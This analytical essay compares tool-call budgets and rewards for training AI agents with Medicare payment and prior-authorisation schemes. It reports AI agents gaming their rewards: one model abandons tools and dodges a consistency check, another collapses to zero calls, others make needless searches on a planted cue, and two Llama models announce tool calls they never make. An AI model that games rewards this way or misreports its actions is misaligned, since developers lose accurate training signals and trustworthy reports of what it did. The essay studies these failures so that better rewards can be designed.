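### Caps, charges and rewards for using few calls

Developers of AI agents have three main ways to set a budget, and each puts a different price on the next call.

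| Design | What one more call costs the agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | Nothing up to the limit, after which calls are impossible | Cuts off long attempts that might have succeeded |
| Charge per call | A set amount each time | Can suppress useful calls if it is too high |
| Reward for using few calls | An amount that depends on the fewest calls in any successful attempt | The target can fall to zero |

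A hard cap is the crudest kind of fixed budget. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, argue that a small fixed cap can end a valid attempt at a complex problem too early, so that training treats it as a failure. They don't measure how often this happens, but the problem is real, because the AppWorld agent completed more of the harder tasks once it had higher limits.

A generous cap is still a useful safeguard. In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave an untrained model with 9 billion parameters up to 20 calls per question. It reached the limit in 15.6% of attempts, and almost all of those ended in a wrong answer. Many of its attempts got stuck repeating similar calls, so a higher limit would probably have wasted more money.

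A penalty for each call can work well. Zeng and colleagues deducted 0.05 per call, which eliminated most of the calls with little loss of accuracy.

The best-known reward for using few calls is OTC, from Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*. It records *n*, the fewest calls in any correct attempt at a question so far. When *n* is above zero, a correct attempt with *m* calls earns

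sin(π·*m* / (*m* + *n*))

Under OTC, a correct answer that matches the record for fewest tool calls earns a reward of 1. The reward falls to 0.87 for twice as many calls and 0.71 for three times as many, and a wrong answer earns nothing. This resembles a bundled payment based on the cheapest case the hospital has treated.

With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter search agent made 0.99 calls per question instead of 1.70 on one set of factual questions, and its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 44.4%. The researchers also trained agents with PPO, an older method, using a simpler reward that starts at 1 for no calls and falls with every call. The 7-billion-parameter agent then made 68.3% fewer calls on the same questions with almost no loss of accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter agent's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 35.5%, probably because it had less stored knowledge and depended more on searches.

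OTC multiplies the reward for correctness by an efficiency reward. When Wang, Qian and colleagues added the two instead, the model increased its reward by making fewer tool calls without getting the answer right. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, and the efficiency reward is 1 for an attempt with no searches and 0.5 for an attempt with four. On a hard question, the agent has a 5% chance of being right without searching and a 40% chance after four searches. Adding the rewards gives an average of 1.05 for not searching and 0.90 for searching, so the agent earns more by not searching. It earns more by searching if the rewards are multiplied, because the averages are then 0.05 and 0.20.

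### When agents stop using their tools

An efficiency reward can still go wrong when the model makes no tool calls. ScienceOne AI's *S1-VL* (2026) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that answers scientific questions about images and can write code to crop or enlarge them. Half of its reward was for a correct answer, 30% for consistent reasoning and 20% for efficient tool use. The efficiency part gave full marks for zero or one call and less for each further call.

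The model stopped using tools. Making no calls earned a perfect efficiency score, and answering without cropping the image also avoided a check that could lower the consistency score. In that check, a judge assessed whether the crop contained the information needed to answer.

To fix this, the developers gave zero calls an efficiency score of zero and added a bonus for using a tool at least once. The efficiency score and the bonus now each counted for 10% of the reward. The model no longer abandoned its tools, but the new reward strongly favors using them. With a correct answer and perfect consistency, the reward is 0.8 for no calls, 1.0 for one call and 0.9 for eight calls, the maximum, so even eight calls earn more than none.

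This again rewards an action, at least for the first call. The harm may be limited here because the developers had already moved examples that gained little from image editing into separate training without tools. On a mix of easy and hard questions, we would expect the same reward to produce a needless call on every easy one.

Ye and colleagues saw a similar collapse with their own implementation of OTC, although OTC gives no reward for a wrong answer. They trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. After training step 300, the largest made only 0.01 calls per attempt, but the two smaller models did not collapse.

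One cause may be that the agent's own attempts set OTC's target, so the target gets stricter as those attempts make fewer calls. Once every attempt in a group makes no calls, GRPO has no successful search to reinforce. A single lucky guess could start the process, because a correct answer without a search lowers the target to zero, and every later search then counts against the agent. Larger models know more and probably guess right more often, which might explain why only the largest one collapsed. But Ye and colleagues describe only one collapsed run, so chance could also explain it.

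Their alternative, CARE-PO, fixes a budget for each training task in advance. A language model takes a successful solution to the task, reduces it to the essential steps and lists the evidence that those steps uncover. The number of steps becomes the budget, *B*. The cost of a new attempt is

*u* = (calls + repeated calls) / *B* + share of the evidence not found

Repeated calls therefore count twice. A correct answer earns

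1 + 0.5·tanh(γ·(1 − *u*))

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so a correct answer always earns between 0.5 and 1.5. The number γ controls how sharply the reward falls with each call. It is 1.5 when a tag in the prompt sets effort to low and about 0.67 when the tag sets it to high. Near the budget, one more call lowers the reward 2.25 times as much at low effort as at high effort. The table gives the reward for a correct answer on a task with a budget of four calls and no repeated calls.

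| Calls | Evidence found | Reward at low effort | Reward at high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | All | 1.32 | 1.16 |
| 4 | All | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | All | 0.55 | 0.71 |

A correct guess made without any calls gets no more reward than an attempt that uses the whole budget, and a wrong guess made without calls gets none. A wrong answer gets partial credit if the attempt uncovered some of the evidence, but always less than a correct answer. Ye and colleagues also add the recorded solution to each group of attempts. If all the new attempts fail without searching, the recorded solution raises the group's average reward, so training discourages the failed attempts.

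None of the three models collapsed under this reward. The next table gives their accuracy, with the average number of calls in brackets, on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that often take many steps.

| Parameters | Untrained | OTC | CARE-PO, low effort | CARE-PO, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 27.5% (8.3) | 28.1% (4.1) | 31.9% (5.0) | 31.9% (7.6) |
| 9 billion | 40.2% (8.3) | 40.6% (5.0) | 39.8% (3.4) | 43.8% (4.4) |
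| 27 billion | 51.3% (10.7) | 52.1% (5.6) | 57.4% (5.2) | 54.7% (6.1) |

The OTC result for the largest model comes from before its collapse. CARE-PO did well at all three sizes, but the extra calls in its high-effort setting improved accuracy over the low-effort setting only in the 9-billion-parameter model.

It isn't clear which part of CARE-PO prevented the collapse, because Ye and colleagues changed the target, the treatment of missing evidence and the composition of the groups together. Their tests of individual parts used the 9-billion-parameter model, which hadn't collapsed even under OTC.

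CARE-PO also caused some underuse. On 2Wiki, a set of shorter questions, the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 63.2% at low effort and 70.4% at high effort. These questions mostly need two steps, but every training task had a recorded solution of at least five calls, so the model had learned to make fewer calls on tasks where there were more to cut. Even on GAIA, a judge found that about a fifth of the calls removed by the low-effort setting were necessary.

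OTC did more damage in the smallest model. On HotpotQA, another set of short questions, the model's accuracy fell from 45.2% to 30.6% as its calls fell from 2.9 to 0.8 per question. CARE-PO at low effort made 1.3 calls and scored 44.8%, so the extra half call evidently helped a lot.

### Budgets that exist only in the prompt

Telling an agent to make fewer tool calls works badly, though it is much cheaper than retraining. When Ye and colleagues stated a call budget in the prompt of the untrained 9-billion-parameter model, its calls rose slightly, from 8.3 to 8.5, and its accuracy on GAIA fell from 40.2% to 35.4%.

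In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested prompts on tasks at three levels of difficulty. Models could mostly solve the easy tasks alone, such as naming the capital of France. The hard tasks were almost impossible without a tool, and some asked about invented facts that no model could have learned. The researchers told the models that tools were expensive and that they should use them sparingly.

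The models cut useful calls along with useless ones. For each call per task that the prompt saved, Qwen3-4B lost 17.3 percentage points of accuracy on easy tasks, 24.1 on medium ones and 42.4 on hard ones. Asking models to think first about whether they needed a tool helped on some easy tasks, but Qwen3-14B still lost 34.7 points per saved call on hard tasks. The same request made two Llama models announce tool calls without making them.

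A simple request to economise doesn't make every model less accurate. Llama-3.3-70B became slightly more accurate on easy and medium tasks and lost almost no accuracy on hard ones. It is a 2024 model, and newer and larger ones may follow such instructions more sensibly. MAI-DxO is encouraging, although it relies on a panel of simulated doctors rather than one sentence in a prompt.

### Who can judge how hard a task is?

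When tasks need very different numbers of steps, a cap or fixed budget has to vary with difficulty, but in theory a penalty per call does not. If the penalty equals the true cost of a call, the agent makes more calls on hard tasks because calls are worth more on those tasks. But training distorts the penalty's effect. GRPO can make even a tiny penalty dominate the training signal on questions the agent always gets right, and an agent that hasn't yet learned to search well gains too little from searching to outweigh any penalty. Varying the penalty with difficulty can partly correct for this.

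Medicare has to judge how difficult a case is from what hospitals report. CJR had separate target prices for patients with hip fractures and for those with major complications, which is a fairly coarse division. Finer adjustments rely more on recorded diagnoses, and hospitals can record more of them, as they did under the readmission penalties.

An AI developer can have the agent attempt the same question many times and count the failures. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) penalizes tool calls only in correct attempts, and only on questions the agent gets right more than 20% of the time. It also caps the penalty so that it can't outweigh the reward for a correct answer when a group of attempts includes both right and wrong ones. Compared with ordinary outcome-based training, this method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's calls from 0.83 to 0.02 per problem on school-level arithmetic, and from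 2.02 to 1.45 on the much harder AIME 2024. Accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8% on the arithmetic and from 33.8% to 37.1% on AIME, but fell by 2.4 points on a third test of intermediate difficulty.

Chen and colleagues gradually reduce the penalty for using more calls as a question's failure rate rises. They multiply the reward by *d* + (1 − *d*)·ε, where *d* is the share of attempts at the question that failed and ε is an efficiency score that falls as an attempt uses more calls. If ε is 0.5, a correct attempt keeps 55% of its reward on a question with a 10% failure rate and 95% on one with a 90% failure rate. Without this adjustment, their agent made 3.5 calls per question on HotpotQA instead of 2.0, and its answers were slightly worse.

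An agent has little to gain from failing on purpose to make a question look hard, because wrong answers earn no reward. But the failure rate doesn't measure whether the agent needs a tool. A question that the agent always answers correctly after one search counts as easy, even if it couldn't answer without the search. And a question that the agent can't answer however much it searches counts as hard, so useless searches are barely penalized. Chen and colleagues reduce the first problem by forbidding tools in at least two of every 16 attempts, which shows whether the agent can answer without them.

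CARE-PO uses a language model to judge difficulty before training, which requires a successful solution to every task. Neither that method nor a count of failures helps much when an agent in use meets a new question, so the agent has to judge the difficulty itself.

Models may already contain the information they need to decide whether to use a tool. Sun and colleagues trained a simple classifier on six models' internal activity just before they began to answer, using 900 tasks for which they knew whether the model could succeed without a tool. Given one new task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. The researchers then used its prediction to start the model's response with a sentence saying either that it needed a tool or that it could answer directly. Tool calls fell by 38% and accuracy by 1.7%. However,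 the new tasks came from the same 15 simulated settings as the training tasks. The method also needs access to the model's internal activity, so only the developer of a closed model could use it.

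## Can appropriateness criteria separate needed steps from unneeded ones?

Appropriateness criteria can separate clearly needed steps from clearly unneeded ones, but they have changed doctors' behaviour less than their designers hoped. Many real cases match none of the written scenarios, and the doctor who wants to do the procedure often supplies the facts that decide its rating. For AI agents, penalising calls that a judge considered unnecessary worked very well in one experiment, but on a simpler problem than most agents face.

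### How experts write the criteria

Researchers at the RAND Corporation and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the standard method in the mid-1980s to measure overuse and underuse. According to *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001), researchers review the evidence on a procedure and write a list of patient scenarios, each defined by symptoms, medical history and test results. One scenario for treating blocked heart arteries, for instance, describes a patient with two diseased arteries, a very abnormal stress test, no more than moderate surgical risk, and severe angina (chest pain from poor blood flow to the heart) despite the best drug treatment. The lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

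Experts on a panel then each rate the procedure alone for every scenario, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They then meet for a day or two, see how the ratings were spread, discuss their disagreements and rate every scenario again, without being pressed to agree.

A median rating of 7 to 9 makes the procedure appropriate for that scenario, 4 to 6 makes it uncertain, and 1 to 3 makes it inappropriate. If the panel disagrees, the procedure counts as uncertain whatever the median. A panel of eight to ten people is usually considered to disagree when at least three members rate the procedure 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9, according to *A conceptual framework and protocol for defining clinical decision support objectives*. Suppose nine experts give ratings of 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9. The median is 7, but the procedure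 is uncertain because three experts rated it 3 or lower and five rated it 7 or higher.

A procedure can be appropriate without being necessary. In an optional third round, the panel can class an appropriate procedure as necessary if failing to offer it would be improper care and the likely benefit isn't small. Researchers use the necessary cases to measure underuse.

The panel also ignores cost. An expensive scan that helps patients slightly more than it harms them could therefore be rated appropriate and still be unnecessary, because the benefit isn't worth the price. Such criteria are better at detecting harmful or useless care than care that is poor value.

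Ratings also depend on the evidence behind them. Fitch and colleagues cite a study in which three panels agreed with each other less about hysterectomy than about heart procedures, for which there were better trials. Early RAND studies found that regions where doctors did more procedures didn't have a higher proportion of inappropriate ones. Cutting the number of procedures in a region that does many would therefore not automatically remove the inappropriate ones.

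### When a back scan is appropriate

The American College of Radiology uses the RAND/UCLA method to rate imaging. Its panel on back pain rates 11 kinds of imaging for seven types of patient. The table gives some of the panel's ratings from *Low Back Pain*.

| Patient with low back pain | MRI without contrast dye | X-ray | CT without contrast dye |
|---|---|---|---|
| New pain, no warning signs, no treatment yet | Usually not appropriate | Usually not appropriate | Usually not appropriate |
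| Pain persists after six weeks of treatment, and surgery is an option | Usually appropriate | May be appropriate | May be appropriate |
| Suspected cauda equina syndrome (pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine) | Usually appropriate | Usually not appropriate | May be appropriate |
| Suspected cancer or infection, or a weakened immune system | Usually appropriate | May be appropriate (panel disagreed) | May be appropriate |
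| Minor injury, osteoporosis, old age or long-term steroid use | Usually appropriate | Usually appropriate | Usually appropriate |

Under the criteria, all 11 kinds of imaging, including MRI, are usually not appropriate for new pain without warning signs, because such pain normally gets better by itself. An older version, reproduced in *Quality care and safety know no borders*, rated X-rays 2 out of 9. The same MRI is usually appropriate if the doctor suspects cancer.

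Criteria like these can be useful because the rating depends on the patient and not on how many scans the doctor orders. But a doctor can easily record a suspicion that is hard for anyone else to check. Old age alone is also enough to place a patient in the last row, so these criteria may rule out few back scans in Medicare, where most patients are 65 or over.

### What happened when doctors received the criteria

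The medical societies' Choosing Wisely campaign began in 2012 and relied mostly on persuasion to discourage the services on its lists. In 2015, Alan Rosenberg and colleagues reported small changes in the use of seven of these services, based on the insurance claims of about 25 million Americans. Scans for uncomplicated headaches fell from 14.9% to 13.4% of the relevant patients, and heart imaging for patients without heart disease fell from 10.8% to 9.7%. Two of the other services became more common. Publishing a list seems to do little by itself. The Virginia programme, which added training and personal scorecards, reduced low-value care by about a tenth.

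The Medicare Imaging Demonstration put the criteria into the software that doctors used to order scans. RAND (2015) reports that 3,340 clinicians placed 117,348 orders over two years. For the first six months, the software rated orders without showing doctors the ratings. For the next 18 months, it showed them the ratings and suggested alternatives. RAND explains that the software could only advise because the law behind the project prohibited prior authorisation (a requirement to get approval before treating).

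According to Fierce Healthcare's *CDS systems still lack imaging appropriateness criteria*, the software could not match most orders to any criterion (63.3% in the first period and 66.5% in the second). Among the orders it could rate, the inappropriate share fell from 11.1% to 6.4%.

That apparent improvement is large, but it applies to only about a third of the orders. Orders rated inappropriate fell from about 4.1% to 2.1% of all orders. Over the same period, the share that matched no criterion rose by 3.2 percentage points, so in principle the whole decline could have come from doctors describing doubtful cases in ways that matched no criterion. There is no direct evidence that they did this, and some doctors must have changed or cancelled orders. *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation* (Timbie, Hussey and colleagues, 2014) concludes that ordering patterns changed only slightly.

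An executive at a company that sells decision-support software told AuntMinnie (*RAND study questions whether decision support really works*) that the project had tested an incomplete set of criteria, not the idea itself. The executive had an interest in saying so, but a tool that can't rate two-thirds of orders is a poor test of what good criteria could do.

In a later experiment with a stronger design, *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging*, Doyle, Abraham and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 3,511 clinicians at a Wisconsin health system to work with or without alerts that appeared when they ordered a scan that was probably inappropriate. The alerts reduced the targeted orders by 6%, but the total number of expensive scans did not change significantly. Doctors may have ordered other scans instead, or the targeted orders may have been too small a share of the total for the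 reduction to be detectable.

Following a rule more closely does not always reduce testing. In another randomised trial, *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, software prompted some clinicians to apply the Ottawa Ankle Rules, which identify the injuries that need an X-ray. The prompted clinicians followed the rules more often but used more ankle X-rays. The prompts may have corrected underuse, or clinicians may have recorded more of the findings that justify an X-ray.

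Congress had already gone further in 2014, when it passed a law making Medicare payment for advanced scans depend on whether the doctor had consulted approved software before ordering them. CMS postponed enforcement several times and ran a trial period without penalties from 2020. It paused the programme from January 2024 because it had found no practical way to verify consultations on claims without wrongly refusing valid ones. Medicare never withheld payment for a scan under the programme, so nobody knows whether enforcement would have worked better than advice.

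### Did stent patients get sicker?

If payment or reputation depends on meeting written criteria, a doctor can meet them by choosing different patients or by describing the same patients differently. Stents, the small tubes that hold a heart artery open, are the best-known test case. In 2009, American heart societies published criteria for stents and bypass surgery based on the RAND/UCLA method. Outside emergencies such as heart attacks, the appropriateness rating depends heavily on the severity of the angina, the drugs the patient has already tried and the stress test result.

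Nihar Desai and colleagues reported in 2015 that the share of non-emergency procedures rated inappropriate in a national registry fell from 26.2% in 2010 to 13.3% in 2014. The drop suggested that the criteria had worked, but the recorded condition of the patients also changed.

| Non-emergency stent procedures | 2010 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of procedures | 89,704 | 59,375 |
| Patients with severe angina | 15.8% | 38.4% |
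| Patients already taking at least two angina drugs | 22.3% | 35.1% |
| Patients with a high-risk stress test or similar result | 22.2% | 33.2% |

Relabelling can't be the whole explanation, because doctors did 34% fewer of these procedures. The number of emergency procedures stayed about the same, which suggests that doctors didn't just reclassify the missing ones as emergencies.

If doctors had only stopped treating the mildest cases, the share of severe cases would have risen but their number would have stayed the same. Multiplying the percentages by the number of procedures gives rough counts for 2010 and 2014. The number of patients with high-risk test results barely changed (from about 19,900 to 19,700), and the number taking at least two drugs rose only slightly (from about 20,000 to 20,800). But the number with severe angina rose from about 14,200 to 22,800.

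So the change in test results and drugs is about what better selection would produce, but the change in symptoms is too large to be explained that way. Angina severity is also the easiest of the three to adjust, because it depends on how a doctor interprets the patient's account. Doctors could have reported some of the rise honestly, for example if they had previously recorded symptoms carelessly. Inappropriate procedures probably did fall, but by less than the official rate suggests.

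### Paying the reviewer for refusals

To keep doctors from judging their own cases, insurers can have someone else review each case before treatment. Private insurers do this routinely, but traditional Medicare almost never did until January 2026, when CMS began a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there can ask for approval before treatment or have the claim reviewed before Medicare pays it. Six private companies, mostly technology firms, do the reviews, and CMS encourages them to use AI.

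Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, these companies can earn money each time they turn down a request that doesn't meet Medicare's coverage rules, but they earn nothing for an approval. The amount is a share of what Medicare would typically have spent. This rewards the reviewer for an action, as the doctor's fee does. The doctor is paid for giving the injection and the company for refusing the request, and neither payment depends on whether the patient gets better.

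CMS has tried to make wrongful refusals unprofitable. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, and doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company gets only one payment per patient for each service, pays to handle resubmissions, and loses the payment if the refusal is overturned. CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments when the company is inaccurate or slow.

A low quality score lowers payments by only 5% to 10%, which may be too little. These figures come from about 1,000 pages of the programme's records, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for and published in September 2026.

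Suppose a company receives 1,000 requests, of which 200 fail Medicare's rules. If it refuses only those, it earns 200 payments. If it also refuses 100 valid requests and 60 of those refusals are later reversed, it keeps 240 payments. A 10% reduction lowers that to the equivalent of 216, which on the payment formula alone is still more than an accurate reviewer earns. The cost of handling resubmissions would reduce this advantage, and CMS can withhold all payment or end a company's contract.

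How well this works depends on how often doctors and patients contest a refusal. A letter from the Office of Rep. DelBene (2026) cites a 2018 inspector general's report on Medicare's private plans, which found that 75% of appealed refusals were overturned. The same report found that only about 1% of refusals were appealed. If appeals are as rare in WISeR, taking back payments after a successful appeal will do little to deter wrong refusals, though resubmissions are easier than appeals and may catch more mistakes.

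The clinician's review may not be fully independent either. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* compared human auditors' pass rates for mental health services before and after the auditors began to see an AI's recommendations. The rates hardly changed for most items, but for several they shifted markedly and the auditors agreed with the AI almost every time. Nobody had established the right answers, so the auditors may have become more or less accurate.

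### WISeR's first results

Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of WISeR's effects in October 2026. They compared traditional Medicare patients' use of the targeted services in the six states with use in the rest of the country. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that over the first six months, back injections fell by 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of the services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not change significantly, which is good evidence that WISeR caused the decline.

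Much of the relative decline in injections in the WISeR states was due to an increase in other states. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, notes that injections fell by 7% in the WISeR states and rose by 14% in the others.

The effect on injections also fell from about 21% in the first quarter to about 9% in the second, while the effect on the other services fell from 21% to 18%. Barnett suggested that doctors may be adapting rapidly and there might be "relatively little change in who gets care". If doctors mainly learn what to write on the form, WISeR will add paperwork without removing much unnecessary treatment.

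Delay may explain part of the early decline. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters CMS sent between January and March warning four of the six companies. In New Jersey, 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the company was supposed to decide within three. In Ohio, the company's online portal missed its extended deadline. According to EFF, the Ohio company had told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. So any early decline in Ohio probably came more from confusion or deterrence than from carefully separating needed care from unneeded care.

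Neprash and Barnett could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The refusal figures raise doubts but don't settle the question. EFF found that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS told Virtix that its pattern of refusals raised questions. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* gives an approval rate in Texas of about 62% on first submission and 84% after review. If both figures cover the same requests, more than half of those not approved at first were eventually approved, either because the first decisions were often wrong or because the first forms were often incomplete.

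*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that federal health officials defend prior authorisation as a way to reduce fraud and contain costs, while some doctors and patients call the WISeR trial "horrendous". A survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, released by a senator who opposes WISeR, found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get in about two. The survey doesn't show how individual patients fared. The companies that replied to CMS mostly blamed the rushed start and said they had fixed most of the problems.

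WISeR's future is uncertain. A House committee approved a ban on funding the programme in June, but that bill stalled. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. The temporary law that now funds the government expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents may try again in the next spending bill.

### An AI agent that searched because of a label

Medicare could never afford to review every service, but AI developers can review every tool call during training. *Spurious Tool Use*, published in September 2026, tested this kind of review on an agent that had learned to use search for a bad reason.

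The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 500 factual questions, which usually benefit from a web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which usually benefit from a Python interpreter. In each training run, they added the same cue to all the factual questions and none of the mathematics problems. The cues, none of which made a search more useful, included a label that looked like a web-index number, the tag "[REFERENCE]", and an instruction to put the final answer between two markers.

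The researchers then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue. The problems came from DeepMath, the source of the training problems, and GSM8K, a set of school-level problems the agent had not trained on.

| Cue and test | Search rate without the cue | Search rate with the cue | Search rate with the cue, after training with a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label, DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
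| Web-index label, GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| Reference tag, DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Reference tag, GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| Answer instruction, DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |
| Answer instruction, GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |

The web-index label increased searching on school-level arithmetic by 39.2 percentage points. The reward for correct answers did nothing to discourage these free steps.

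The effect did not occur with every cue. When the researchers instead added programming cues to the mathematics problems, the agent didn't use Python noticeably more on factual questions. The researchers think this is because the agent had learned to search well but not to use Python well. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45% and 50%.

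To test this explanation, the researchers swapped the cues. Search-like cues on mathematics problems did not meaningfully increase Python use, and programming cues on factual questions raised needless searching by at most 3.5 points. A cue therefore seems to matter most when it resembles a tool the agent has mastered. But the experiment included only one well-learned tool, so it can't show that more capable agents are generally more vulnerable to cues.

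The researchers then added a penalty. A small language model, GPT-5 Nano, read the question, the name of the tool and what the agent had typed into it, and decided whether the call was necessary. The reward was

*R* = 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.5 for each unnecessary call

A correct answer therefore earned 0.5 after one unnecessary search and −0.5 after three, which is less than a wrong answer earned with no calls.

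The penalty almost eliminated the needless searches (last column of the table). In all six tests with the cue present, the agent trained with the penalty was more accurate than the agent trained with the cue but no penalty. It was also more accurate than an agent trained without the cue in five of the tests, but less accurate in one (55.2% versus 59.0%).

The judge could only take reward away, because a bonus for necessary calls would have encouraged the agent to make more of them. Its instructions were to assess whether the question needed the tool at some point, not whether each call added anything to the previous ones. A tenth search on a factual question could therefore pass as necessary, and with a bonus the agent would have earned more for each repetition. The penalties for useless commands in *Lean4AgenticRL* avoid the same problem.

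A judge that only penalizes unneeded steps can still cause underuse if it makes mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a rejected search loses 0.5, and a search raises the chance of a correct answer by 30 percentage points. If the judge wrongly rejects 60% of such searches, the expected gain and the expected penalty are both 0.3, so the agent gains nothing by searching. The study reports the penalty's effect only on mathematics, where a search was almost never needed, so we don't know whether the agent also gave up useful searches on factual questions.

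The researchers planted the cues themselves, and the judge had an easy task, which was mostly to recognise that a mathematics problem doesn't need a web search. They trained only one 7-billion-parameter model, once per condition. The effect depended on a very strong association between the cue and factual questions. With the answer instruction, needless searching on DeepMath rose by 11.7 points when 80% of the training questions with the cue were factual, but did not rise when 70% were. But such strong associations may occur in practice, because developers often combine datasets that each have their own prompt format.

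### Written rules, reference solutions and AI judges

These cases suggest three ways to decide whether a step was needed, and each has its own typical mistakes.

| Method | Typical error | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Written rule | Many cases fit no scenario, or the scenario omits something important | Change the recorded facts |
| Reference solution | It counts a valid alternative as unnecessary | Guess at the listed steps, if extra calls are free |
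| AI judge | It misjudges what the agent needed, or overlooks repetition | Take steps that look useful |

A written rule is easy to apply and inspect. It is hardest to game when the agent can't influence the facts the rule depends on. "Search only if the question concerns events after a certain date" is fairly safe, because the agent doesn't write the question. "Search only if you are unsure" is riskier, because training could teach an agent to express doubt before every search, much as some heart doctors may have learned to record severe angina.

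A reference solution is more precise. Scoring the chemistry agent's calls against such a solution removed nearly all of the surplus calls once the reward included precision. But someone has to write a solution for every training task, and an agent loses reward if it finds a better route.

An AI judge can handle tasks for which nobody has written a rule or a solution, so it is probably the only one of the three that works for open-ended tasks. But its judgments depend on how necessity is defined. The judge in *Spurious Tool Use* counted a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without it, and it treated double-checking as unnecessary. That rule is sensible for school arithmetic but would be a bad one for an agent that calculates drug doses, where even a small chance of catching an error can justify a check. A competent model may also manage without a tool that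 a weaker agent needs.

Developers can test a judge by rerunning some of the tasks without the calls it rejected and seeing whether the agent still succeeds. They could also use the results to reward the judge for accuracy, with equal penalties for wrongly rejecting a call and wrongly approving one. Rewarding it for each rejection instead would give it the same incentive that WISeR's reviewers have.

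## When should actions still be rewarded, and how?

Rewarding actions makes sense when an agent would otherwise never try a useful step, or when the measured result leaves out part of the step's value. Even then, the reward works best when it is small, conditional or temporary. Health economists similarly argued in the 1980s for paying hospitals partly by a fixed price and partly for what they do.

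### The argument for a mixture

In 1983, Medicare began paying hospitals a fixed price per stay instead of reimbursing their costs. *Provider Behavior Under Prospective Reimbursement* (Ellis and McGuire, 1986) models a doctor who decides how much hospital care a fully insured patient gets, and who cares about both the patient's benefit and the hospital's profit. α is the weight the doctor gives to a dollar of patient benefit relative to a dollar of hospital profit. Ellis and McGuire thought α was probably between 0 and 1, because hospitals have power over the doctors who work in them.

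Suppose the first day in hospital is worth $950 to a patient and each later day is worth $100 less than the one before. Each day costs the hospital $400. The sixth day is worth $450 and the seventh $350, so the patient should stay for six days. The doctor's α is 0.5.

- If the insurer reimburses all costs, the hospital's profit is zero however long the patient stays. The doctor orders every day that has any benefit, which means ten days. If the insurer pays $50 a day more than the cost, the doctor also orders an eleventh day, although it does the patient slight harm.
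- If the insurer pays a fixed price, each day reduces the hospital's profit by $400. The doctor orders a day only if half its value is more than $400, so the patient goes home after two days.
- If the insurer pays a smaller fixed price plus half the costs, each day reduces the profit by $200. The doctor orders a day if half its value is more than $200, so the patient stays for six days.

In general, if the insurer reimburses a share *r* of the cost *c*, the doctor stops when the value of another day, *m*, has fallen to the point where

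α·*m* = (1 − *r*)·*c*

The best stopping point is where *m* = *c*, so the best share is *r* = 1 − α. The earlier formula for the right bonus, *b* = *c* − *w*·*k*/*V*, gives the same answer for a provider who bears the full cost of a step and values success at a fraction α of its true value.

A mixture also makes the fixed part of the payment smaller, so hospitals gain less from admitting people who need little care and lose less on people who need a lot.

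This is difficult because the insurer has to know α. Ellis and McGuire suggest estimating it by comparing how much providers cut services when they bear the cost with how much well-informed patients would cut if they bore it themselves. If providers cut twice as much, α is about one half. But doctors differ, so a single rate will overpay some and underpay others.

An AI developer needs this remedy less, because the developer chooses how much the agent gains from success and can in effect set α to 1. The remedy matters again when the grader's score leaves out part of the value of a good result, because the agent then undervalues success much as the doctor does.

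### Testing the mixture

*The Effects of Introducing Mixed Payment Systems for Physicians* (Brosig-Koch, Hennig-Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) tested the argument on 213 students in a revised version of the Bonn experiment. Most treated nine imaginary patients under pure fees or pure capitation, and then treated the same patients under a mixture of the two. The patients again needed five services on average. The researchers kept the highest possible profit the same under every method.

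| Payment per patient, in experimental units | Most profitable number of services | Average number chosen | Share of the possible benefit that patients got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per service | 10 | 7.11 | 73% |
| 3.6, plus 1.6 per service | 8 | 6.92 | 74% |
| 6.4, plus 1.2 per service | 6 | 5.50 | 91% |
| 8.4, plus 0.8 per service | 4 | 4.67 | 94% |
| 9.6, plus 0.4 per service | 2 | 3.66 | 80% |
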